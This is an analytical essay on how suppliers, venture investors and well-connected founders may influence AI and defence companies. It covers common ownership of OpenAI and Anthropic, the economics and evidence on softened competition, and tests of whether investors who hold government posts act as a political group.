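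A contract can also influence a company without anyone making a threat. When AMD pays Anthropic as it installs AMD's chips, installing them becomes cheaper, and Anthropic's engineers have a financial reason to design for them. Revenue targets give a company a reason to sell more, sooner. On this evidence, suppliers can probably influence which chips an AI firm uses, where it trains its models, how it sells them and how fast it expands. No contract terms made public so far let Amazon or Google decide what Claude will refuse to do, whether Anthropic delays a model for safety reasons or who runs the company. A supplier could still try to bargain over these things in private, and outsiders might never learn of it.

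Strategic investors do not always want more ownership. Amazon holds notes that would raise its share of Anthropic to 23.6 per cent if it converted all of them, but a cap in the notes prevents full conversion, and Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing. A large stake without votes lets a company profit from a rival's success while others are responsible for running it.

### Where venture funds have more say

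Venture funds once had more power at Anthropic than they do now, as the company's charters show. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. Under an earlier charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either that director or 61 per cent of the board (five people on a seven-member board). By October 2026, loops could find only one special power left in the charter. If the investors' director did not approve some kinds of share issue, anti-dilution protections for existing shareholders took effect. A separate agreement with investors, not public at the time, may have contained other powers. After the listing, the general vote fills the three seats that the trust does not, and the founders decide that vote.

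This sequence fits the way venture funds bargain. Anthropic granted investors a director when it needed their money, and its founders took a majority of the votes when investors were competing to buy in. Founders Fund and Sequoia Capital may make a great deal of money from their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. But votes on Class A stock cannot pass a resolution at Anthropic that four founders oppose, and OpenAI's foundation appoints its directors. A venture investor who has changed a major decision at either company since then must have done so through persuasion, a personal relationship or some other position they held.

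Younger companies, by contrast, still depend on their investors for the next funding round. A founder's supervoting shares are little help if the company cannot pay its staff. Because militaries buy slowly, many defence startups remain dependent on investors for longer than software firms do.

At the largest defence startups, investors and founders are sometimes the same people. Trae Stephens of Founders Fund co-founded Anduril and is its executive chairman, so he helps run a company his fund has invested in. Anduril does not publish a full list of its shareholders or their votes. Even a full list would not show all of his influence, because a chairman can shape what a weapons company builds and which contracts it pursues without a shareholder vote.

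## When the same investors own competing AI firms

An investor with little say at any one AI company might still weaken competition by owning stakes in several competing ones. Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund, for example, have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Economists call this common ownership. They worry that a company has less reason to take a rival's customers if its own shareholders would lose money on the rival's shares.

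Companies with common owners keep separate managers and plans, unlike merged companies, which share one management. O'Brien (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, treats a full merger as the extreme case, in which the same people own and control all of both companies. In a cartel, competitors agree to fix prices or share out customers. Common ownership can weaken competition without such an agreement, because each company's managers may decide separately that a price war would hurt their shareholders. In an interlocking directorate, one person or one investor's representatives sit on the boards of competing companies, but an investor can own shares in two rivals without a seat on either board.

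### How many investors OpenAI and Anthropic share

In June 2026, WIRED found that roughly 90 venture firms and other money managers had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV's report on the analysis, they made up almost 42 per cent of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. In September, the New York Times counted at least 95 shared investors, out of roughly 230 in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Both counts use PitchBook's records, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and the difference between them may reflect better records as well as new investments. The true number could be higher because private companies don't have to publish lists of their shareholders.

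*30 investors can't lose* (Do, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that found at least 30 of the more than 700 investors in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic had stakes in all three. Many of the same investors had also backed xAI before SpaceX bought it.

Almost 30 of the 90 investors on WIRED's list are private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often spread their investments across companies. The rest are venture firms and angel investors (wealthy people who put their own money into startups). The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have all taken stakes in both companies. Counting investors treats a fund with a tiny second-hand holding the same as Amazon, so the count cannot show how much of either company the shared investors own or what they can make it do.

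The overlap will probably grow if OpenAI also lists on the stock market. Funds that buy shares across the whole market would then hold both companies, as they already hold competing airlines and banks.

### Why investors stopped choosing sides

Venture firms traditionally backed only one company in each new category, because a board member with a stake in a direct competitor had a conflict of interest. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) calls backing both companies "once taboo". Sequoia first invested in OpenAI in 2021, and by February 2026 it was expected to join an Anthropic funding round of more than $20 billion.

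Sound Ventures, the firm of Hollywood talent manager Guy Oseary, was one of the first to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already backed OpenAI when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Oseary in about 2023. Before investing in Anthropic, the firm got the consent of both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer article.

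The simplest reason for the change is that AI companies needed more money than their original backers could supply. Venture funds had also grown, and companies were staying private for longer and raising more rounds. Missing the winner costs a fund far more than also backing the loser. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group said that few large funds want to admit they missed both OpenAI and Anthropic. The conflict of interest has also become less serious for most investors, because a fund that owns a fraction of a per cent of a company and has no board seat learns few of its secrets.

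Some investors still back only OpenAI or only Anthropic. In June 2026, NDTV named Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital as investors in OpenAI alone, and Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst as investors in Anthropic alone. Menlo had raised a special $750 million fund from many smaller investors in 2024 to invest more in Anthropic, and Thrive set up a similar one for OpenAI. The AI firms' need for capital made it acceptable to back both, and the prospect of owning part of the winner made it attractive, but these examples show that investors did not have to do so.

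The old rule was also looser than the word "taboo" suggests. Eldar and Grennan (2023), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, found that most startups now share a venture investor with at least one other startup in their industry. Many of these startups do not compete directly, because an industry is a broad category. But four firms, including G Squared, invested in both Uber and Lyft before either company listed. The overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors is unusual mainly because the two companies are so large and compete so closely.

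### How a manager might weigh a rival's profit

The theory begins with a disagreement among shareholders. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic wants it to take business from OpenAI whenever that is profitable, but someone with equal stakes in both companies gains nothing if Anthropic earns an extra $1 billion and OpenAI loses $1 billion as a result. Anthropic's managers therefore cannot satisfy both shareholders.

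Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out the framework that most later work uses. It assumes that a manager tries to maximise a weighted sum of the shareholders' returns, giving more weight to shareholders with more control. Each shareholder's return includes profits from any competitors they own. Kennedy, O’Brien and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, write the result as follows. The managers of firm *j* act as if they were maximising their own profit plus *C*ⱼₖ times the profit of each rival *k*, where

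*C*ⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ

- βᵢⱼ is the fraction of firm *j*'s profits that belongs to owner *i*, and βᵢₖ is the same owner's fraction of firm *k*'s.
- γᵢⱼ is owner *i*'s control over firm *j*, meaning how much the managers of *j* care about that owner's returns.
- Σᵢ means that we add up the results for all the owners.

If *C*ⱼₖ is zero, the managers ignore the rival's profit, as economists normally assume. If it is one, they value a dollar of the rival's profit as much as a dollar of their own company's, and the two companies behave like a merged firm.

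These weights also go into a measure of how concentrated a market is. The ordinary Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, in percentage points. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 5,000 for two equal firms, because 50² + 50² = 5,000. The modified index (MHHI) adds a term for every pair of companies with common owners:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ *C*ⱼₖ *s*ⱼ *s*ₖ

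Here *s*ⱼ and *s*ₖ are the market shares of firms *j* and *k*, and a firm's weight on its own profit, *C*ⱼⱼ, is one. With two firms, the formula becomes *s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*C*₁₂ + *C*₂₁)*s*₁*s*₂. The first two terms add up to the ordinary HHI, and economists call the third the MHHI delta.

### The same stake in different companies

Suppose that one investor owns 10 per cent of each of two equal firms, and that nobody else owns part of both. Suppose also that control is proportional to shares owned, as most studies assume. If a different founder owns the other 90 per cent of each firm, the numerator of the formula is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. Each firm therefore puts a weight of 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2 per cent, on its rival's profit. The table shows the weight when other people own the 90 per cent.

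| Owners of the other 90 per cent | Does the shared investor have votes? | Weight on the rival's profit | Points added to the HHI of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One founder | Yes | 1.2% | 61 |
| Nine people with 10% each | Yes | 10% | 500 |
| Ninety people with 1% each | Yes | 53% | 2,632 |
| A vast number of tiny holders | Yes | 100% | 5,000 |
| Any of these | No | 0% | 0 |

The investor's financial interest is the same in every row, but a 10 per cent stake can make the firms act as a monopoly or make no difference, depending on who holds the remaining shares and whether the investor can vote. US competition authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800. The two founder-owned firms would fall below the 100-point threshold, while the firms with tiny holders would reach fifty times that threshold.

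The 100 per cent result is hard to believe. Small shareholders own 90 per cent of the firm and lose money when it competes less hard with its rival, and together they could outvote the shared investor nine to one. The formula gives them almost no weight because it multiplies each owner's control by that owner's stake, and when the holdings are tiny, these products add up to almost nothing. Small shareholders often do not vote, which gives a large investor more influence than its percentage suggests, but that does not mean managers ignore everyone else.

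The formula can even imply that a firm values a rival's profit more than its own. If the shared investor owned 10 per cent of the first firm and 20 per cent of the second, and tiny holders owned the rest, the first firm would put a weight of 200 per cent on its rival's profit. It would give up a dollar of its own profit to earn the rival anything over 50 cents. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership in America*, applied the theory to the companies in the S&P 500 share index. Taken literally, it implied that more than 10 per cent of these companies were shifting profit to others for their owners' benefit by 2017. They called the theory's predictions "unrealistically strong" and concluded that economists do not understand corporate governance well enough.

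O'Brien, who helped to develop the theory, also writes that economists have no accepted formula for calculating how much control a minority stake gives an investor. Directors owe a legal duty to the company and to its shareholders in their capacity as shareholders of that company, so a director who sacrifices the company's profits to help a competitor risks breaking the law. Managers' bonuses also usually depend on their own company's profit.

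Kennedy and colleagues set out three conditions that must all hold for a shared investor to soften competition: the investor must have influence over the managers, it must gain from using that influence to soften competition, and the managers must have a personal reason to go along. An investor may well not meet the second condition. A fund that owns airlines may also own the companies that sell them aircraft and buy their tickets, and those companies would suffer if airlines flew less and charged more.

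Supporters of the theory answer with evidence on executive pay. *Common Ownership*, a review by Ederer and Tecu (2025), describes research by Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz, who found that chief executives' wealth was 10.5 per cent less sensitive to company performance at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at the 25th. On this account, shared investors need not tell anyone to compete less, because they can approve pay that gives managers little reason to compete hard.

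### The dispute over air fares

The best-known evidence comes from US airlines. The same large fund managers own shares in most of them, but different airlines fly different routes, so researchers can compare fares across thousands of routes with different degrees of common ownership. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) did this for 2001 to 2014 and found that fares rose on a route when its MHHI delta rose. On the average route in 2014, common ownership added about 2,000 points to the index, ten times the increase that the authorities then presumed harmful in a merger.

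High fares might have attracted the shared investors instead of resulting from common ownership. To test for this, Azar and colleagues used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of another fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' airline holdings for reasons unrelated to air fares. Fares still rose more on the routes where the purchase increased common ownership most.

Critics object mainly to the index, the MHHI delta, which multiplies the ownership weights by market shares. An airline's market share depends on its fares. O'Brien and Waehrer (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, warned that studies of this kind are likely to find a connection between prices and the index even if common ownership has no effect.

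Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tested this by replacing either the market shares or the ownership data with placebo values. The connection with fares disappeared when they replaced the market shares but remained large when they replaced the ownership data, which suggests that market shares produced the original result. They also noted that at least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied. The original study assumed that shareholders of bankrupt airlines were still in control, and the effect shrank considerably without that assumption.

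Kennedy and colleagues left out market shares and looked only at the weight that, in theory, managers of airlines with shared owners give to rivals' profits. They used the BlackRock purchase and airlines' membership of a share index to isolate changes in ownership, and found that these weights had either no connection with fares or a negative one. They then built a model of the market in which managers could give rivals' profits any weight from zero to the full amount the theory predicts. The data were consistent with zero weight but not with the full amount. The fund industry's trade body paid for this research, though Kennedy and colleagues state that it had no input.

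Azar, Schmalz and Tecu published a reply to Dennis and colleagues, and other economists have since tried methods that avoid the disputed index. Ederer and Tecu (Tecu also co-wrote the original study) report that Park and Seo's 2019 results were consistent with that study. In 2022, Azar and Ribeiro found an effect much smaller than the theory predicts. In a study of breakfast cereal, the data best fitted a model in which companies maximise their own profits, though the study could not rule out that they place a small weight on rivals' profits. Common ownership may therefore have raised some air fares, but the evidence does not support anything like the 100 per cent weight in the table.

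Companies may also respond to common ownership by staying out of each other's markets. Newham and colleagues, whose work Ederer and Tecu describe, found that when a brand-name drug lost its protection, generic drug makers were less likely to enter the market if they shared more owners with the brand's maker.

### Startups that share a venture investor

Airlines have scattered shareholders, and the funds that invest in them also hold shares in thousands of other companies. Venture firms have fewer companies to watch and more influence over each. Evidence on startups is therefore more relevant to AI than evidence on airlines, and it is more favourable to shared investors.

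A director normally may not pass a business opportunity that belongs to one company to another, so a venture investor who sits on the boards of two similar startups risks liability. Between 2000 and 2016, eight US states allowed companies to waive this liability. Eldar and Grennan used data on about 15,000 startups from 1995 to 2018 to compare startups incorporated in these states, before and after the change, with those incorporated elsewhere. They found that the new laws made a startup 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another startup in its industry.

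They then estimated how the additional shared investors affected startups. A startup with a shared investor raised 1.14 more rounds of funding, which is a lot when the median startup raises two. It was also less likely to fail and more likely to list on the stock market or find a buyer. The gains were larger when the venture investor on a startup's board also sat on other startups' boards, while startups with no venture investor on the board gained little or nothing. Eldar and Grennan conclude that directors carry useful information between companies and steer each opportunity to the startup best placed to use it.

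The study measures benefits to startups, which customers may not share. A startup may list at a higher valuation because it has a better product or because it has less competition. Shared investors also made a startup more likely to be sold to another company in the same portfolio, which counts as a success for the investor but may leave customers with one fewer supplier. Eldar and Grennan acknowledge that something else connected with the new laws could explain part of the effect.

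Taylor, Li and Liu (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied drug startups whose direct competitor had just made progress on a similar drug. The sample covered 1,045 projects in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, at 481 American startups with 764 venture investors between 2015 and 2018, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How common ownership of start-ups improves innovation efficiency*. If the two companies shared a venture investor, the startup that had fallen behind was less likely to continue its project and less likely to get more venture money. Investors also redirected such startups to other research.

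This is direct evidence that shared investors reduce competition, but patients do not necessarily lose. Two companies developing nearly the same drug may waste money that could pay for a different one. Taylor and colleagues found stronger effects where research was more expensive, which suggests that investors wanted to avoid paying twice. They also found stronger effects where there were already few competitors, which suggests that investors wanted market power for the surviving drug. On balance, they judge that the practice appears to benefit society. In an earlier draft, Li, Liu and Taylor put more emphasis on the harm. They reported that 39 per cent of the startups shared an investor with a close competitor, but that competition suffered only in limited circumstances, such as where the investor had a larger stake.

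Research on larger companies helps explain why shared ownership can either reduce or increase innovation. A new invention may take customers from competitors, so an investor who also owns shares in those competitors has less reason to fund it. The invention may also give competitors ideas they can use, and a shared owner profits from those too. Antón and colleagues, whose findings Ederer and Tecu summarise, found less innovation where commonly owned companies sold similar products and more where they used similar technology. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products and use similar technology, so we can't tell from these findings which effect would be larger.

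### What shared investors could change at AI firms

If shared investors softened competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, we might expect higher prices, less spending on new models or an understanding that one company would sell mainly to businesses and the other to consumers. The theory gives little reason to expect this at present. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, so they belong in the table's bottom row. Anthropic's founders and trust decide who sits on its board, and OpenAI's foundation decides who sits on OpenAI's. Unless the founders or the foundation have a financial interest in the other company, the weight on the rival's profit is zero on both sides. Zero is only a starting point, because contracts could give a supplier some control that its shares do not, as Microsoft's once did at OpenAI.

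The largest shared owners may not want OpenAI and Anthropic to compete less. Nvidia sells chips to both companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power, so they earn more when AI firms race to build larger models. A venture fund with stakes in hundreds of startups that pay for AI models also benefits from competition that keeps those models cheap. Shared investors have kept funding both companies, whereas in the drug study they withheld money from the company that was behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have so many investors that they could probably have replaced any single venture firm that withheld money.

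Leaked plans are a more realistic danger, because an investor needs no votes to pass on information. A venture firm with information rights in both companies could learn one's costs or timetable and mention them to the other. Eldar and Grennan's results suggest that information does travel between startups through shared investors, and even if the average startup benefits, a few could be seriously harmed. Eldar and Grennan cite a Delaware case in which the security company Alarm.com accused an investor, ABS Capital, of using confidential information to help another company in its portfolio. The judge dismissed the claim in 2018, so the case is better evidence that companies fear leaks than that leaks happen. At OpenAI and Anthropic, leaks are more likely to come through the cloud companies, which see prices and technical details in the course of business, than through venture investors, most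 of whom have no director on the board to inform them.

Shared ownership could also, in principle, make AI safer. Suppose a company could earn $2 billion by releasing a model before completing its safety tests, but the release would cost its competitor $3 billion in lost sales. Managers who cared only about their own company's profit would release it. Managers who gave the competitor's profit a weight of more than two-thirds would wait, because the loss to their shareholders would exceed the gain. At a weight of 1.2 per cent, they would still release it. Even managers who gave the competitor's profit full weight would count only losses to companies the investors own, so releasing a model that harmed the public but neither company could still look profitable.

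A lawsuit about coal shows how investors might try to slow a whole industry, and why that is contentious. Texas and several other states allege that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street used their stakes in competing coal companies to make them produce less, partly through pressure over climate goals. The three fund managers together owned more than 30 per cent of each of the three listed producers in one important coalfield. According to Ederer and Tecu, the states point out that these producers cut output while privately owned ones did not, and that prices and profits rose. A federal court refused to dismiss the case in August 2025, but it did not rule on whether the allegations were true. Shareholders who asked AI firms to delay their models for safety could face the same accusation, because a delay that protects the public may also raise prices.

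Having the same venture investors probably doesn't affect OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices or release dates, though leaks are the main reason for doubt. Common ownership probably matters more among younger companies, which depend more on their venture investors. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has invested in two makers of military drones, Anduril and Shield AI. If it decided that one company's drone duplicated the other's, it could press for a change of plan or decline to fund the next version, as investors did with competing drugs. That might save money on a redundant weapon or leave the armed forces with fewer drones to choose from.

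## Whether connected investors and founders act as a group

Sharing investors seems to do little to reduce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but investors might still use their connections to influence governments. Many people who finance AI and weapons companies have known each other for decades, own parts of the same startups and have former colleagues in the Trump administration. Such connections, even combined with similar opinions, do not by themselves make them a political actor. Members of a trade union can act together because they have a procedure for deciding what to demand and some way of staying united when a strike costs them money. Nobody has documented such a procedure among technology investors as a whole, so the case that they act as a group has to rest on their actions.

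### Mills's power elite and Dahl's test

The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that a loose circle of people could rule without a formal organisation. He wrote that corporate executives, military leaders and a few top politicians made the most important national decisions in the United States, while Congress dealt with lesser ones. In his view, their interests coincided, above all in military spending, and they came from similar families, had attended similar colleges and knew one another socially. Mills gave particular weight to how they chose newcomers, because people who admit and promote others like themselves remain similar even when their origins differ. He thought they coordinated deliberately only at times, and that their common interests were stronger than their factions and quarrels.

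Mills also warned against inferring officials' policies from their backgrounds. A rich official may champion the poor, a self-made one may serve the established rich, and another may have the job because of expert knowledge. To find out what officials do with their power, researchers have to study their decisions.

The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that people can frame the belief that "they" run things so that nothing could disprove it. If the visible leaders turn out not to be in charge, a believer can propose hidden leaders behind them, and others behind those. Dahl therefore set three conditions for showing that an elite rules:

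1. The supposed elite is a well-defined group.
2. There is a fair sample of important decisions on which the group wanted something different from other likely groups.
3. The group regularly got its way in those cases.

Without the first condition, a researcher could count anyone who wins as part of the elite afterwards. The second excludes decisions that would have been the same without the elite's influence. If generals and investors both want more drones, we cannot infer anything about the investors' power from an order for drones. The third prevents the researcher from treating one success as a pattern. Dahl also distinguished a group's resources from its unity, since a rich group that cannot agree may achieve less than a poorer one that can.

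Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in the early 1960s that powerful people can also keep a proposal from ever coming to a decision, which Dahl's test misses because there is no contest to count. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) objected that this idea mixes up cases where somebody covertly blocks a proposal with cases where prevailing values and institutions make the proposal unlikely without anybody acting. Investors who privately persuade an official to drop a rule on AI testing have used power, but if the official never drafts the rule for fear that China would pull ahead, the investors may benefit without having done anything.

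The sociologist William Domhoff, in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research* (2007), defends Mills on practical grounds. He argues that outsiders can seldom tell who won a political fight until archives open or participants talk, because politicians take credit and conceal their reasons. Domhoff therefore combines several signs of power: who has the most wealth, who holds the key posts, who wins disputes and whom well-informed people consider powerful. He re-examined New Haven, where Dahl had found no ruling elite, using Dahl's interviews as well as documents that had not been available to Dahl. He concluded that landowners and their allies had dominated the city. Some of the mayor's papers became public only in the late 1990s, about forty years after the events.

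Any conclusion about investors in the present administration is therefore provisional. Dahl's test is still the better guide to what people did, because wealth and official posts show only what they are in a position to do.

### How to draw a map of connections

Researchers usually map elite networks from membership lists. They put people in the rows of a table and organisations in the columns, and enter a 1 wherever a person has belonged to an organisation. The example below uses six people and four organisations. PCAST is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts.

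| Person | PayPal's early executives | Facebook's (now Meta's) board | PCAST in 2026 | Founders Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| David Sacks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marc Andreessen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trae Stephens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If *a*ᵢₖ is the entry for person *i* and organisation *k*, the number of organisations that persons *i* and *j* have in common is

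*n*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *a*ᵢₖ *a*ⱼₖ

For Andreessen and Zuckerberg, this is (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 2. The researcher then draws a line between every pair whose number is above zero. Nine of the 15 pairs get a line. Thiel has a line to all five of the others, so nobody is more than two steps from anybody else. On paper, this looks like a close-knit group with Thiel at its centre.

The map has no dates, although the PayPal executives worked together around 2000 and Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, four years before the president appointed the council. Its links also depend on which columns we include, and Musk has none if we leave out PayPal. The map also omits rivalries. Musk and Zuckerberg are two steps apart on it, but they run competing AI companies.

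Large organisations distort such maps further, because a list of *n* members produces *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. OpenAI's roughly 230 investors would be joined by about 26,000 lines, though most pairs have probably never spoken to each other.

Other connections, such as the stakes that Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz both hold in Anduril, are easy to document. Many people have also moved from the industry into government. The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* cites a count by the news organisation ProPublica of more than three dozen employees, allies and investors connected to Musk, Thiel, Andreessen or Palmer Luckey who have taken federal posts. However, "ally" can be defined loosely, and the four men run separate businesses.

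A line between two people on a network map shows that they had an opportunity to talk. To show that they made a decision together, a researcher would need something like a message, a signed agreement or the testimony of someone who was present.

### Investors in public roles

Six people illustrate the movement between investing and government.

| Person | Investment background | Public role | Conflict-of-interest arrangements |
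|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | General partner of Craft Ventures | White House adviser on AI and crypto until March 2026, then co-chair of PCAST | Sold some holdings and received waivers for others |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz until late 2024 | White House senior policy adviser on AI, from the start of the administration | Left the firm before taking the post |
| Michael Kratsios | Formerly chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Thiel's investment company, and an executive at the AI data company Scale AI | The president's science and technology adviser and co-chair of PCAST | Had to disclose his finances publicly and sign an ethics agreement |
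| Emil Michael | Former Uber executive and startup investor | Under secretary of defence for research and engineering, from May 2025 | Same requirements as Kratsios |
| J.D. Vance | Worked at Mithril Capital, which Thiel co-founded, then started Narya Capital with backing from Thiel and Andreessen | Vice-president since January 2025 | Discloses his finances, but the criminal conflict-of-interest law does not cover vice-presidents |
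| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | Member of PCAST and of the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board | Files a confidential disclosure |

A former employer and a current investment raise different concerns. Krishnan no longer works for Andreessen Horowitz, so any sympathy for its policies may come from belief, gratitude or the hope of a future job. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), written for a campaign group critical of the firm, lists former partners' government posts among its means of influence, but as Mills warned, a person's career cannot establish such influence. Sacks and Andreessen, by contrast, were still partners in firms that could gain or lose from government decisions while they advised on policy.

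Sacks could do both jobs because he was a special government employee, a category meant for temporary experts. Such employees may keep a private employer while working for the government for up to 130 days in any 365. In a September 2025 letter, eight members of Congress questioned whether he had exceeded this limit (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). They calculated that he would have reached it on 25 July if he had worked every business day. The White House replied to such doubts that it counted only days on which he did government work, and Craft Ventures said he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley. A year has about 260 working days, so someone who spent half of them in government would just reach the limit. The number of days he worked was not public.

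Federal law normally bars officials from taking part in particular matters that affect their own finances. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) describes a memo saying that Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. They kept some hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. On 5 March 2025, the White House counsel waived the resulting conflict for matters "of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry" (The Lever, *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*). Sacks could therefore work on rules for the whole industry, but this wording does not cover a contract or case involving one company.

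The White House reasoned that the remaining crypto stakes made up less than 3.8 per cent of Sacks's investments and were too small to affect his integrity. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged this in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) and asked for the total value of his investments. If Sacks had $1 billion invested, for example, 3.8 per cent would be $38 million. Warren also noted that the Office of Government Ethics only had to be consulted, and that the president had recently dismissed its director.

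Sacks's AI holdings caused a larger dispute. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR report, found that he had sold stakes in companies including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics, called his documents "sham ethics waivers" that let him profit from his position. Sacks answered that serving had cost him money, that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the ethics office had approved his waivers. The number of investments is a poor guide to their value, since almost any software company now has some tie to AI. But Sacks's answer about what he sold doesn't address his critics' main concern, which is the investments he kept.

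Sacks left the post in March 2026. Reuters reported that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he expected to advise on a broader range of technology as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors. The White House had announced the council's first members the day before, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) names Kratsios as the other co-chair and Zuckerberg as a member. The change of title may not have mattered much, since CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called Sacks a top Trump adviser on AI in September.

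Andreessen's newest post is on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's civilian leaders on strategy, modernisation and the make-up of the armed forces. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, named him as one of its 13 members in 2026. Robert Lighthizer, a former trade representative, chairs the board. Andreessen Horowitz backs weapons companies and the drone maker Skydio, all of which could gain from a change in what the Pentagon wants to buy, though the board does not award contracts.

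The Next Web explains that members with no other government job disclose their finances on a form that the public cannot see. They must step aside from particular matters that affect their investments. General advice on strategy usually falls outside the legal meaning of a particular matter, even if it would help a whole portfolio of drone companies. Andreessen may therefore not have to step aside very often, although The Next Web suggests he might. There is no public evidence that he has broken a rule.

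Supporters of these appointments argue that the Pentagon spent decades buying overpriced equipment from a shrinking number of contractors while startups were developing better drones and software, and that the people who financed those startups know things career officials do not. This argument is reasonable, because officials who have never run or funded a technology company may struggle to judge one, and a rule that excluded everybody with an investment would exclude much of the expertise. But an investor who sincerely believes startups make better weapons would give the same advice as one who wants to make money from them. Outsiders cannot tell which kind of investor is giving the advice, and the confidential form makes it harder to check.

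### Putting the investors to the test

Even Dahl's first condition is hard to meet. The group might be PayPal's former executives, Thiel's past employees, the partners of Andreessen Horowitz or everyone with a large stake in AI, and each definition includes different people. If we take the group to be the investors and founders named in the tables above, the next step is to find decisions that other powerful groups opposed.

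The investors' clearest win came in December 2025, when President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Sacks had promoted the idea, which the White House had shelved several times. Andreessen publicly supported it, while people in both parties opposed it, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. But OpenAI and Google, two of the most powerful companies in the industry, had also lobbied for the measure, Michigan Public reported, so the order does not show that the investors would have won without them.

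A second case gives better evidence about one person, Sacks. Trump rejected a draft order on AI and cybersecurity hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. The version he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day government review of advanced models, whereas an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because AI companies could comply without delaying their models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026).

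If Sacks's objection caused the change, that was influence in the strict sense. He had left the post of AI adviser two months earlier, so his access to the president probably mattered more than his title. But one adviser's objection doesn't show that investors acted as a group, and there is no evidence that other investors asked him to make it. The case also illustrates Bachrach and Baratz's point, because a 90-day review disappeared from the text before anyone outside government could argue for it. The public knows of the review only because the draft's withdrawal became news.

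Even if both orders count as wins for the group, it would win both by luck a quarter of the time if each side had an even chance on each order. There is also evidence that Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff and a career political consultant, was in charge rather than the group. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the undisputed coordinator of AI policy for eight months. Sacks could object to a draft, but Wiles managed the departments that wrote and carried out the policy.

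Open disputes among the investors and founders further weaken the idea that they act as a group. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether the company could restrict how the armed forces used Claude. Hoffman (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind* that the fight "splintered Silicon Valley". David Ulevitch, who runs Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism fund, opposed Anthropic's position. He argued that elected leaders and the law should set the limits, and that people serving the country should have the best tools. OpenAI was more accommodating to the Pentagon. Microsoft, which had recently agreed to invest in Anthropic, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

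The dispute also gave investors conflicting interests. Founders Fund owned shares in both Anthropic, which the Pentagon was punishing, and Anduril, which depended on the Pentagon's goodwill. In June a presidential memorandum on military AI still excluded Anthropic, though Breaking Defense reported that it allowed a waiver for the company's Mythos model. This treatment is hard to explain if Anthropic's backers were part of a group that controlled defence policy.

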